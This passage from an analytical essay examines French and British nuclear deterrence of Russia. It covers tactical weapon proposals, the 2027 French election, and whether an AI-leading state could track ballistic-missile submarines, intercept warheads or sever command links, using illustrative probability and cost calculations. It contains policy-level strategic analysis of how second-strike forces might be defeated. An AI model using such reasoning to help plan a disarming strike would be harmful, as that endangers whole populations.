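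Hoell suggests that France, Britain and Germany could divide the work of deterrence. French and British submarines would threaten Russian cities, French cruise missiles would deliver warnings, and nuclear systems based in Germany would threaten Russian staging areas and supply lines. The German-based systems would provide an option between a warning and the destruction of cities, but Germany would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or renegotiate its obligations. The plan also depends on the three governments trusting one another with their targets, and France and Britain are only starting to coordinate.

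Some European voters seem more willing than experts to trust France and Britain. In an October 2025 survey for the Munich Security Conference, nearly half of the Germans who wanted to keep relying on nuclear deterrence preferred that France and Britain provide it. The Norwegian institute NUPI, however, describes the two arsenals as much less robust than the American one and says it is "far from obvious" why other states should trust a deterrent based on them.

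### A British tactical weapon

Several British analysts want to close the gap with a new weapon under British control, which the planned F-35As would not provide. UK Defence Journal's *Britain should build new sub strategic nukes says report* describes how the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, called for such a weapon, much as Bowen did for Policy Exchange. A "sub-strategic" weapon is meant for limited use rather than an all-out attack.

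An example with invented numbers shows the attraction of threatening a limited strike. Suppose Russia values success at Narva at 10. A full British strike would do damage of 1,000, but Moscow thinks it only 0.5 per cent likely, so the expected loss is 5. A limited strike would do damage of only 30, but Moscow thinks it 40 per cent likely, so the expected loss is 12. Only the limited threat deters Russia, because its expected loss is greater than the gain.

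Lavikainen (2026) argues more broadly in *Theatre nuclear weapons in NATO's deterrence* that credible extended deterrence requires a flexible response. An alliance must be able to deny the enemy victory as well as threaten it with unacceptable losses, which requires a full range of nuclear and conventional forces. In an article that Freedman quotes, the political scientists Mark Bell and Fabian Hoffmann go further, saying that France and Britain would have to expand their tactical options and show that they were willing to use them first.

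The calculation leaves out Russia's reply. Russia has about 1,800 short-range warheads, and Britain might build a few dozen. If Britain answered one Russian weapon with one of its own, Russia could use three more, and after a few rounds the prime minister would again have to choose between launching the submarine's missiles and accepting defeat. A tactical weapon would make Britain's first response more believable, but not its threat to launch those missiles. Freedman also objects to the assumption that Europe would have to answer in kind. He thinks Russian leaders could not treat any use of nuclear weapons as low-risk, and notes that Putin has not used them even against Ukraine, which has none.

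Britain would struggle to build the weapon soon in any case. It is already spending £15 billion on Astrea, its next submarine warhead. Bunde and colleagues think developing an air-launched warhead would be far harder than raising the stockpile to its ceiling of 260. Freedman doubts that either country has the capacity or the inclination to make tactical weapons in large numbers. Britain would probably do more to protect Narva by spending the money on conventional missiles and troops, which it could use without starting a nuclear exchange.

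### Why officials say "complement"

French and British officials have good reasons to avoid the word "replace", because their forces cannot do everything that American ones do and claiming otherwise might encourage Washington to leave. Freedman expects neither government to push for a more prominent nuclear role unless the United States definitively abandons NATO. In January 2026, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told members of the European Parliament that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States should "keep on dreaming".

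The word also describes how the forces might work together. Marcuz points out that NATO can respond to aggression at any level, including with a small nuclear weapon in reply to a small Russian one, whereas France would cross the nuclear threshold only in the most extreme stage of a war. He therefore expects NATO's nuclear forces to act before France's in most crises, though both might send signals at the same time. In the Narva case, Moscow would have to consider an early American response and a later French one. This is a good argument that France adds something to American protection, but it also suggests that France could not replace it, because without the United States there would be no early response.

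Stokes, a former director of nuclear policy at NATO, and the French diplomat Astrid Chevreuil think NATO and French nuclear doctrines are closer than their reputations suggest. NATO gave up nuclear artillery and short-range nuclear missiles after 1991, and any NATO or French nuclear strike by aircraft would now be meant mainly to change the enemy's mind. But NATO also prepares to keep fighting a conventional war under nuclear threat, while France refuses to give its nuclear weapons any role in fighting one. A French nuclear warning might therefore come during a battle that a NATO commander was trying to keep conventional.

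Stokes and Chevreuil also worry about sending Rafales to allied bases during a crisis. If Russia thought the aircraft were there only for show, it might attack to test whether France meant what it said. They want France and the host countries to agree on access, communications and air defence beforehand. They propose direct links between the French Strategic Air Forces and NATO's commands, and regular French briefings to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body. Marcuz would extend the existing talks among the American, British and French governments to cover operations as well as policy.

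These proposals would make the French force a better complement, but most assume that the United States remains in a working NATO. Bunde and colleagues want Europeans to prepare for American withdrawal too, without giving Washington the impression that it is no longer needed. They suggest that European alternatives might renew American interest in staying, though Washington could just as easily take them as a sign that it can leave.

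### What the 2027 election could undo

All of this depends on the French president, and France elects a new one in spring 2027. Marine Le Pen's National Rally has led the polls. The party supports the nuclear force but opposes sharing it, and in early 2023 it proposed a constitutional ban on sharing. Hoell thinks such a ban would legally rule out extended deterrence.

That probably goes too far. Macron's policy does not share the weapons, so a ban on sharing them could leave it legal, depending on the wording. The party would also need both houses of parliament to pass the same text, and then a referendum or a three-fifths vote of the two houses together. Le Pen's approval of Macron's refusal to share the weapons suggests she might accept parts of his policy.

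However, a French president could end the promise without changing the constitution. Since France's vital interests have no public definition, a new president could decide privately that they stopped at the German border. Submarine patrols would continue as before, so Estonia might not find out until Russian troops were in Narva. Moscow would judge for itself whether the promise still held. Bunde and colleagues report that allies already worry about parties friendly to Russia coming to power in France or Britain.

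Hoell notes that a mainstream president has surprised the allies before, when de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command in 1966. He argues that a European guarantee would be more durable than the American one only if it rested on treaties, integrated command structures and forces already deployed abroad, which survive a change of government. Forward deterrence has very few of these. The treaty between France and Poland promises help against an armed attack, but not nuclear protection. Most of the rest consists of declarations, steering groups and exercises, which a new president could stop within weeks.

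The British promise depends less on this election. Britain's nuclear force is committed to NATO, and both Labour and the Conservatives support a NATO-first defence policy. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, also backs Britain's leadership in NATO, though Bunde and colleagues expect it to resist anything that looks like a European nuclear project. But if neither the United States nor a new French president were willing to defend Estonia, its nuclear protection would normally consist of one British submarine carrying about 40 warheads on American-made missiles.

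## Could an AI leader find the submarines?

That submarine would deter nobody if an enemy could find it and sink it before it fired. No country can plausibly do this today, but an AI leader might learn how. An AI leader here means a state whose lead in AI is large enough to give it military technology that others cannot match in time.

In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. A state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the command links so that the order to retaliate never arrived, or stop the missiles in flight. To destroy the weapons, it would first have to locate them, which for France and Britain mainly means finding the submarines on patrol.

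### Why submarines are hard to find

A missile submarine can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search mainly with sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and background noise, much of it from ships, masks it. Designers have also spent decades making hulls, propellers and machinery quieter. The British and French boats that collided in 2009 evidently did not detect each other in time.

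Stefanick (2025), a Brookings Institution fellow who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calculates in *Undersea nuclear forces* how long a search would take. A submarine can move into water that the hunters have already searched, so they can never be certain of finding it. If one complete sweep of the area takes time T, the chance of finding the submarine within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), which reaches 95 per cent after three sweeps.

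In Stefanick's example, ten American attack submarines, which specialise in hunting other vessels, look for five Russian missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres. He favours the searchers by assuming that they know roughly where each boat patrols, detect anything within 10 kilometres and face no interference. They would still need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given boat, and a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five would be about 10 per cent.

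France and Britain don't publish their patrol areas, so the same method gives only a rough estimate. If ten such hunters searched 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic for one French submarine, a sweep would take 208 days, so they would have a 29 per cent chance of finding it during a 70-day patrol. They would then have to track it until the day of the attack.

An enemy could avoid the search by waiting outside the port and following the boat out. The United States did this to Soviet submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, recalled that the Americans "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines, in port or at sea. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones, and for years those heading for the open Atlantic had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. French and British boats are quieter and reach the open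 ocean much more easily, but each navy's boats all sail from a single base, so an enemy knows where to wait.

Navies respond by checking for followers, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". The departing boat takes a planned route past friendly sensors, so any follower has to pass them too. Britain has plans that should help. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes a proposed network of ships, drones and AI-assisted listening devices for finding and tracking submarines across the North Atlantic, mainly Russian ones, including any that wait for a British or French boat to leave port. Kaushal and Black argue in the *RUSI Journal* (2026) that a sensor barrier in the Norwegian Sea alone would not be enough to constrain Russian operations at sea.

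### How AI could combine weak signals

Avoiding false alarms is harder than detecting a faint signal. A searcher who divided those 10 million square kilometres into 100,000 squares and checked each one every hour would make 2.4 million checks a day. If the sensor gave one false alarm per thousand checks, it would report 2,400 false alarms a day along with the one or two real submarines.

Requiring a second sensor of a different kind to confirm each detection greatly reduces false alarms. If the second sensor is wrong as often as the first, but for unrelated reasons, both will give a false alarm in the same square only once in a million checks, or two or three times a day. However, the system will also miss more real submarines. If each sensor independently detects a submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time.

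AI could do better by looking for patterns in the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether any of them has detected something. A faint sound, a slight magnetic disturbance and a possible wake might together be good evidence. Stefanick agrees that this method is better at detecting weak signals, but it requires sending far more data from remote sensors to a computer, over links that an opponent can jam.

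The table draws on Stefanick and on *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long technical essay by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation.

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar, which only listens | Noise from the boat | Boats are getting quieter and oceans noisier; it gives a direction but no reliable distance |
| Active sonar, which sends out pulses | Echoes, even from a silent boat | Range of perhaps 50–100 km; it gives away the searcher |
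| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | A few hundred metres, or a claimed 6 km for the most sensitive |
| Radar satellites | Slight traces of a wake at the surface | Poor results when the boat is slow and deep or the wind is strong |
| Laser satellites (lidar) | Light reflected from the hull | Depths of about 200 m; cloud and sea ice block the beam |
| Underwater drones | Depends on the sensors they carry | Short endurance; signals between drones can reveal them |

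### The case that an AI lead would be enough

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has been the main obstacle to finding submarines. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A leading state could then afford enough radar satellites to watch nearly all the world's oceans continuously, laser satellites to detect submarines that leave no wake, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first of a new group of radar satellites in 2028.

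Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of that pays for office work that AI might do. If AI did all of it for nothing, the companies would still have their production costs, which are 31 to 51 per cent of current spending. To cut spending to a tenth, they would also have to reduce production costs by two thirds or more. Pimpale thinks they could, because many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. His example is a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 and may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. In his longer essay, though, he names large-scale production as the biggest uncertainty in the scheme.

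Speed matters as much as cost. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years, while a new submarine would take five to seven years even if advanced AI did most of the design. The defender might therefore spend several years with submarines that the attacker could find.

European programmes are slower than that. According to Naval News' *Future French Ballistic Missile Submarines will be named Invincible-class* (2026), France began full-scale development of its next missile submarines in 2021 and cut the first steel in 2024, 12 years before the first boat is due to sail. The class has to last until the 2080s. France can replace the sonar and software, but it can do little to change the hull's size or steel construction.

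### Physics, decoys and a hundred thousand drones

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond". In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez also thinks a threat to them is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and he calls the gains evolutionary.

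Better sonar software may not be enough to find the submarines. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so hearing the same boat from twice as far away means picking out a signal four times weaker. For the ten hunters in the Atlantic to detect a boat at 100 kilometres instead of 10, their software would have to pick out a signal a hundred times weaker. That improvement would be decisive, raising their chance of finding the French boat during its patrol from 29 per cent to over 96 per cent. But software cannot recover a signal that noise has completely swamped, and Stefanick notes that tracking systems can fail even with unlimited computing power if there are too many false alarms. Warming may also make the submarines harder to detect. In simulations, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that it shortens detection ranges in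 most of the North Atlantic and western Pacific areas covered.

Satellites don't have to rely on sound, but they have other problems. A laser satellite would register any object about ten metres across as a possible submarine. It also needs clear skies, and the North Atlantic is often cloudy. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. Waiting works better against Europe's small force than against a larger one. If each boat has clear sky above it three days in ten, independently of the others, two boats will both be exposed on about one day in 11, and all four boats in a force of four on about one day in 123. A captain could avoid detection by going deeper than the laser reaches, though Pimpale says China is working on a version that reaches 500 metres.

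Drones are the only one of these tools that could follow a submarine for weeks. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study in which a large drone with an advanced power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would last about 12 days, so covering one French patrol would take six drones in relay. Each replacement would have to be near the submarine when the previous drone ran low on power. If drones can signal to one another over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take 100,000 of them, spaced 10 kilometres apart, with many more in transit or under repair.

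Stefanick calls this impractical. Pimpale's argument about costs partly answers the objection. At an invented price of $1 million per drone, the fleet would cost $100 billion, but at $100,000 per drone it would cost $10 billion. Small nuclear reactors might solve the endurance problem, although Stefanick thinks a drone with a quiet reactor would be nearly as large and expensive as an attack submarine. Cheaper drones would still need to communicate with each other, and the submarine could hear any signal that carries 10 kilometres. Any government would also notice 100,000 drones spreading across the Atlantic.

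The defenders would use the time to make the search harder. They can jam radar satellites and send out decoys. The simplest decoy is a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker, which needs no AI. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that a new detection system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how the target boats sound. Anyone training such a system on French boats would usually have only one at sea to record.

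Other experts expect the searchers to win. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding missile submarines from future sensors might become impossible. Stupples, an expert quoted in Asia Times, forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Graham and Singer report in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is already building a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space. But the network is concentrated in the western Pacific, where China can maintain and defend it, and French and British submarines have little reason to go there.

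Stefanick has the stronger argument for competition between rough equals. But he assumes that rivals will improve their sensors at about the same pace, and that new technology will reach the defender's home waters before an enemy can use it far away. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right under those conditions but points out that a large AI lead would remove them. Neither France nor Britain could count on matching an AI leader's pace. Noise and distance would still limit detection, but nobody knows how close today's methods are to those limits. The 20-year forecast is therefore much less reassuring about an AI leader than about Russia as it is now.

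### Two boats to find

All these writers focus on larger powers. Stefanick covers the United States, Russia and China. Pimpale mostly leaves out Britain and France for lack of space, but says much the same tactics would work against them. However, an attacker would have far less to find, since neither country has mobile launchers and together they usually have only two submarines on patrol.

If the attacker can track each boat independently with probability 0.9, its chance of tracking both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The table extends this calculation to larger numbers of boats. France and Britain could currently put at most six to sea.

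| Boats at sea | All tracked, at 0.9 each | All tracked, at 0.99 each | One method, with a 0.9 chance of finding every boat and otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

If two boats are at sea and the attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding each, it has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one boat carrying 40 to 80 warheads. Few governments would accept those odds of losing their largest cities. With six boats, the chance rises to 47 per cent. Extra boats help most when the attacker's tracking is good but not excellent, because at 0.99 per boat, even six leave only a 6 per cent chance that at least one escapes.

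The figure of 0.81 also assumes that the enemy has to track both countries' submarines. If it wanted to disarm only France and believed that Britain would stay out, it would have one boat to track, and its chance of success would be 0.9. This gives France and Britain a reason to convince others that an attack on one would bring both into the war.

An attacker would have trouble knowing how reliably it could track the submarines. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. An attacker tracking French submarines could test its system by checking whether the submarine it thought it was following came home to Brest. But France's small fleet, though easier to track than a large one, completes only about five patrols a year, which gives the attacker few chances to test. If the system were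 right ten times out of ten over two years, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing a rate of 99 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 patrols without a mistake, or nearly 60 years. The attacker could check more often by sending an attack submarine to look, but the French might notice and change their methods.

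*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an attacker must not only find the submarines but destroy them all before any can fire, and might have to fire many warheads at stretches of ocean to be sure. The essay argues that this probably would not work against a major power, but that small nuclear states are much more vulnerable to a disarming strike. Destroying two submarines would take fewer warheads than destroying a dozen.

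The attacker may be able to weaken deterrence without striking at all. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A French president who suspected that an enemy was following the only boat on patrol would be much less likely to risk a nuclear war for Estonia, even if the suspicion was wrong.

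### When one discovery finds every boat

The multiplication in the first two columns of results works only if the boats' fates are independent, meaning that finding one boat makes the attacker no more likely to find the next. That is a reasonable assumption when the attacker finds boats through luck or individual mistakes, such as a noisy pump on one boat or a careless departure by another crew.

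A breakthrough in sensing by an AI leader, such as a way to recognise the wake of a deep, slow submarine from space, would be different because a method that works on one boat will probably work on all of them. The last column shows the extreme case, in which the method has a 90 per cent chance of finding every boat and a 10 per cent chance of finding none. The attacker's chance of total success is then 0.9 whether there are two boats or six, so the four extra submarines add no protection.

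Pimpale's most speculative example is detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit. A submarine's reactor may produce a billion billion neutrinos a second, and no shielding can stop them. But because neutrinos pass through almost everything, existing detectors have to be huge (one in Japan uses 50,000 tonnes of water) and are useless for finding submarines. Pimpale hopes that certain quantum effects might allow far smaller detectors, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is physically possible. If it is, every nuclear-powered submarine in range would be detectable whenever its reactor was running.

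France and Britain get some protection from having built different submarines. An AI system that had learned to recognise the sound of a Vanguard's machinery might have learned nothing useful for recognising a Triomphant. But this helps only against methods that depend on a boat's particular sound. Any large steel hull moving through water creates a wake and a magnetic disturbance, and Stefanick says that changes in hull design make little difference to the wake.

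Shared weaknesses can also hurt the attacker. If France discovered that a decoy or patrol depth defeated the new sensor, it could tell Britain, and the attacker might lose track of both boats on the same day. The two governments would gain more from exchanging such discoveries quickly than from adding a boat or two to the patrol, but doing so would require sharing some of their most closely guarded secrets.

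### More boats at sea, and aircraft on land

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, France ordered extra patrols that put three of its four missile submarines at sea at once, The War Zone's *France Has Increased Its Ballistic Missile Submarine Patrols* reported. The second sailed on 1 March and the third around 17 March, according to The Connexion's *France ups defence and deploys three of its four nuclear submarines*. If Britain had one boat out at the same time, an enemy with a 0.9 chance of tracking each boat would have had a 0.66 chance of tracking all four, compared with 0.81 on an ordinary day with one French and one British boat at sea.

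The last of the three French boats sailed three weeks after the invasion began. An AI leader planning a surprise attack would try to give no such warning, and Pimpale considers a peacetime attack the most feasible kind because most of the target's forces are then in known places. Each extra departure also gives an enemy another chance to start trailing a boat, and no navy can keep all its available boats at sea for long. Coordinated patrols could keep a third boat at sea for more of the year, which would be more useful against a surprise attack than a surge that starts too late.

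French aircraft offer protection that more submarines cannot, because a breakthrough in finding submarines would not help an enemy destroy a Rafale in Sweden. Suppose France has dispersed armed aircraft to nine bases, three of its own and six in allied countries, and that an enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the aircraft at each. Its chance of succeeding at all nine is 63 per cent. If it also has a 90 per cent chance of finding every submarine by a single method, its chance of destroying everything is about 57 per cent. The aircraft raise the chance that something survives from 10 per cent to 43 per cent. Four more submarines could not do this, because the same method would find them too.

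These numbers make the aircraft look more useful than they are. The surviving force might be two Rafales with one missile each, and they would have to get through the air defences of a technologically superior enemy. A surviving French submarine could do far more damage from much further away. The radar satellites that an AI leader built to look for submarine wakes could also watch airfields, so the two forces' chances of survival are not entirely independent. France keeps its nuclear weapons at home in peacetime, so it would have to arm and disperse the aircraft before the attack, which requires warning that an attacker would try hard not to give.

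The Rafales would also be a much stronger deterrent against Russia than against a distant AI leader like China, since they could hardly reach Beijing. Against China, France and Britain would depend almost entirely on their submarines.

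## Could an AI leader stop the missiles or the order to fire?

A hidden submarine deters an enemy only if its missiles can reach their targets and its crew can learn that it should fire them. An AI leader could try to prevent either. If it struck first, its missile defence would face only the weapons that survived, so the defence would not need to be perfect.

### The price of stopping one more missile

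Missile defence has usually failed because stopping an additional missile costs more than building one, a comparison known as the cost-exchange ratio. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles can always afford to add more. He thinks a large AI lead could reverse this. If a state automated most of the design and production work, its interceptors might cost $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile, so the rival would spend more on each added missile than the state would spend to stop it.

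Pimpale envisions tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. They would ram missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are easy to see and the warheads are still on board. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a launch to reach the missile in time. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how many interceptors a defence would need.

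A simplified version of their method, with assumed figures, gives an estimate for a French submarine. Suppose its missiles burn for 180 seconds and the defence takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and respond. An interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second can then reach targets up to 600 kilometres away, an area of about 1.1 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so the AI leader needs roughly 450 interceptors in orbit to have one in range. To have one for each of the boat's 16 missiles, it needs about 7,200. If France built missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, the number would rise to about 33,000. These figures assume that all 16 missiles are launched at once. A submarine fires them one after another, which would help the defence because new interceptors would keep arriving overhead.

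The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress on costs, assumes $22 million per satellite and a service life of five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). At that price, the AI leader would have to spend about $10 billion for each missile France added to the salvo. A tenfold saving would reduce this to $1 billion, still far more than a missile costs. But Stein and colleagues use a best-case price of $1.3 million before launch, which they think nobody is likely to achieve. A tenfold saving on that would reduce the cost to about $60 million per French missile, and the AI leader might well spend less than France for each missile added. Pimpale's argument therefore depends heavily on a starting price that nobody knows yet.

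### Golden Dome, Moscow and China

The most ambitious missile defence under way is America's Golden Dome, which Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect against missile attacks of every kind, including from Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that such a system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The version it assessed would have 7,800 armed satellites, which could engage about ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO's conclusion that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm the system.

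The Pentagon's plan is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. A second stage would add new technologies by 2035. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), 12 companies working on space-based interceptors had passed ground tests, and flight tests were to begin in 2027. The Cipher Brief reports that Guetlein has said he will not produce the interceptors unless they are "affordable and scalable". He also warned that the effort would probably end without additional funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, and in September the Senate majority leader indicated that Congress was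 unlikely to approve that funding.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without showing that it can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Their examples of smaller attacks include a single Russian submarine firing 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. A French ballistic-missile submarine carries 16 missiles and an estimated 80 warheads, so a defence against France would have to stop an attack nearly as large.

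Israel's interceptors reportedly stopped about 85 per cent of the missiles and drones that Iran launched in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* That record looks more encouraging, but Israel is a small country defending against slower weapons from a known direction, and a 15 per cent failure rate would be far more destructive if the warheads were nuclear.

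Russia has kept nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow since Soviet times, and their number is usually estimated at 68. If France aimed all 80 warheads at the city and every interceptor stopped one, 12 would get through. At the same success rate, Russia could stop all 40 warheads on a British submarine, but if it fired two interceptors at each warhead to be safe, it could engage only 34 of them. Most other Russian cities have no comparable protection. China has tested interceptors against ballistic missiles in mid-flight since 2010, but it has not revealed a deployed system large enough to protect the country.

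### Eighty warheads against a very good defence

An AI leader might do much better than any of these. Suppose one French boat survives and fires all 80 warheads. If the defence stops each warhead with probability s, independently of the others, an average of 80 × (1 − s) get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − s⁸⁰. Each cell below gives that average, followed by that chance.

| Warheads fired | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
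|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (one British boat) | 4; 99% | 0.4; 33% | 0.04; 4% |
| 80 (one French boat) | 8; over 99.9% | 0.8; 55% | 0.08; 8% |
| 120 (one of each) | 12; over 99.9% | 1.2; 70% | 0.12; 11% |
| 160 (two French boats) | 16; over 99.9% | 1.6; 80% | 0.16; 15% |

A defence that stopped 99 per cent of warheads would more likely than not let through at least one of 80 French warheads. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 80, it would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.94 per cent. Three layers of defence, each stopping 90 per cent of what reached it, would come close, at 99.9 per cent, if they failed for unrelated reasons. In practice they would probably share some sensors and software, so an error that let a warhead past one layer might let it past the others.

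Shared failures can also help the defence. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of stopping everything and a 1 per cent chance of stopping nothing, perhaps because France has found a decoy that fools it. On average 0.8 warheads still get through, but the chance that any do is 1 per cent instead of 55 per cent. The AI leader would still face a small chance of losing 80 targets, and France could not improve its odds by firing more warheads of the same kind.

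A missile defence becomes far more dangerous to France and Britain if the enemy can also find submarines. An enemy might have a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the two boats on patrol and a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, with every attempt independent. The submarine hunt alone would leave a 19 per cent chance that at least one boat escapes, while the defence alone would leave a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the boats' 120 warheads lands. With both, the chance that any warhead lands would fall to about 9 per cent.

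### How much leakage would deter whom

Specialists disagree about whether a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that most academics think how much of an arsenal survives makes little difference unless the attacker can destroy nearly all of it, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. He says the US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

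It would be absurd for a government to accept being hit by eight French warheads in order to take Narva. The same threat might not deter a government that thought a nuclear war was about to start anyway, since it could expect eight warheads if it struck first and many more if it waited. An authoritarian ruler safe in a bunker might also tolerate losses that an elected government would not. But even the 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion in a large city would deter most governments unless the alternative looked terrible.

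Extended deterrence would weaken before deterrence of attacks on France itself. A French president deciding whether to threaten nuclear war to defend Estonia would know that only a few French warheads might get through, while all the warheads the enemy fired back would. That would make the threat less believable, even if France could still do enormous damage.

France's single warning strike would be the first option that a good missile defence made useless. Against a defence that stops 90 per cent of warheads, France would have to fire 29 to be 95 per cent sure that at least one would land, and Moscow or Beijing would not see 29 incoming warheads as a limited warning. A failed warning could be worse than none, because it would show the enemy that its defence worked. France could instead use an air-launched cruise missile, which flies too low for interceptors in orbit to hit, but the aircraft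 carrying it would first have to get within a few hundred kilometres of the target.

### What more warheads would buy

The increase that Macron announced in March 2026 would help most against a mediocre defence. If the defence stops 90 per cent of warheads, 20 extra warheads would put an average of two more on target. If it stops 99 per cent, France would need 100 extra warheads to land an average of one more. Doubling a single boat's load from 80 to 160 warheads would raise the chance that at least one gets through a 99 per cent defence from 55 to 80 per cent, but the added 80 would be more than a quarter of France's current stockpile.

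It also matters whether France puts the additional warheads on existing missiles or new ones. An interceptor that hits a missile during the boost phase destroys every warhead on board. If interception succeeds against each missile 99 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 missiles gets through is 15 per cent, whether they carry five warheads each or ten. Loading more warheads onto the same missiles would increase the damage from a missile that got through, but not the chance that one did. More missiles, or missiles that burned faster, would raise that chance, but France has announced neither as part of the increase.

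Decoys may be better value. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a defender who fails to stop the missile early has to work out which objects are real. Suppose France sends three convincing decoys with each of its 80 warheads, making 320 objects, and the AI leader has 200 interceptors that never miss. If the AI leader cannot tell the objects apart, it will hit 200 of them at random and miss about 30 warheads.

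AI could help sort real warheads from decoys, since it is good at this kind of pattern recognition. But Winter-Levy points out that it would have to learn from data about the other side's decoys, and that side has good reason to hide or falsify the data. When France tests an M51 missile, foreign radar can detect only what France chose to put on the missile. A state can therefore mislead a much more advanced rival by staging its tests carefully.

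The interceptors are also vulnerable. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, which estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a 40 to 1 cost advantage over undefended interceptors in orbit. Russia and China have tested weapons that destroy satellites, though these were probably much more expensive than the small weapons in the study. France and Britain have never shot down a satellite, so they would first have to develop the means.

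Other ways of delivering a nuclear weapon would avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Winter-Levy mentions underwater drones and bombs smuggled into the target country in advance. A smuggled bomb would be a poor basis for French or British deterrence, because either country would have to hide it in a foreign city in peacetime, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. An underwater drone launched from a submarine is more plausible, but neither government has announced one.

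France would probably have some time to respond if an AI leader began building a missile defence. Trump's optimistic estimate for building Golden Dome was three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished system. The thousands of launches needed to build it would also be impossible to miss. But an AI leader that already had the interceptors could install better software for recognising decoys overnight, and that would be much harder to notice.

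Pimpale also suggests slowing the leader's AI programme, for example by disrupting its supplies, or negotiating limits on interceptors and satellites. He doubts that a leader would sign a treaty that helped only the other side. Sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained the systems that mattered, and it might start a war.

### Orders already on board

The command links carry warning of an attack to the president or prime minister, and the leader's orders to the forces. They also let crews check that an order is genuine. If an enemy cut these links at the right moment, a submarine might survive with all its missiles but receive no order to fire.

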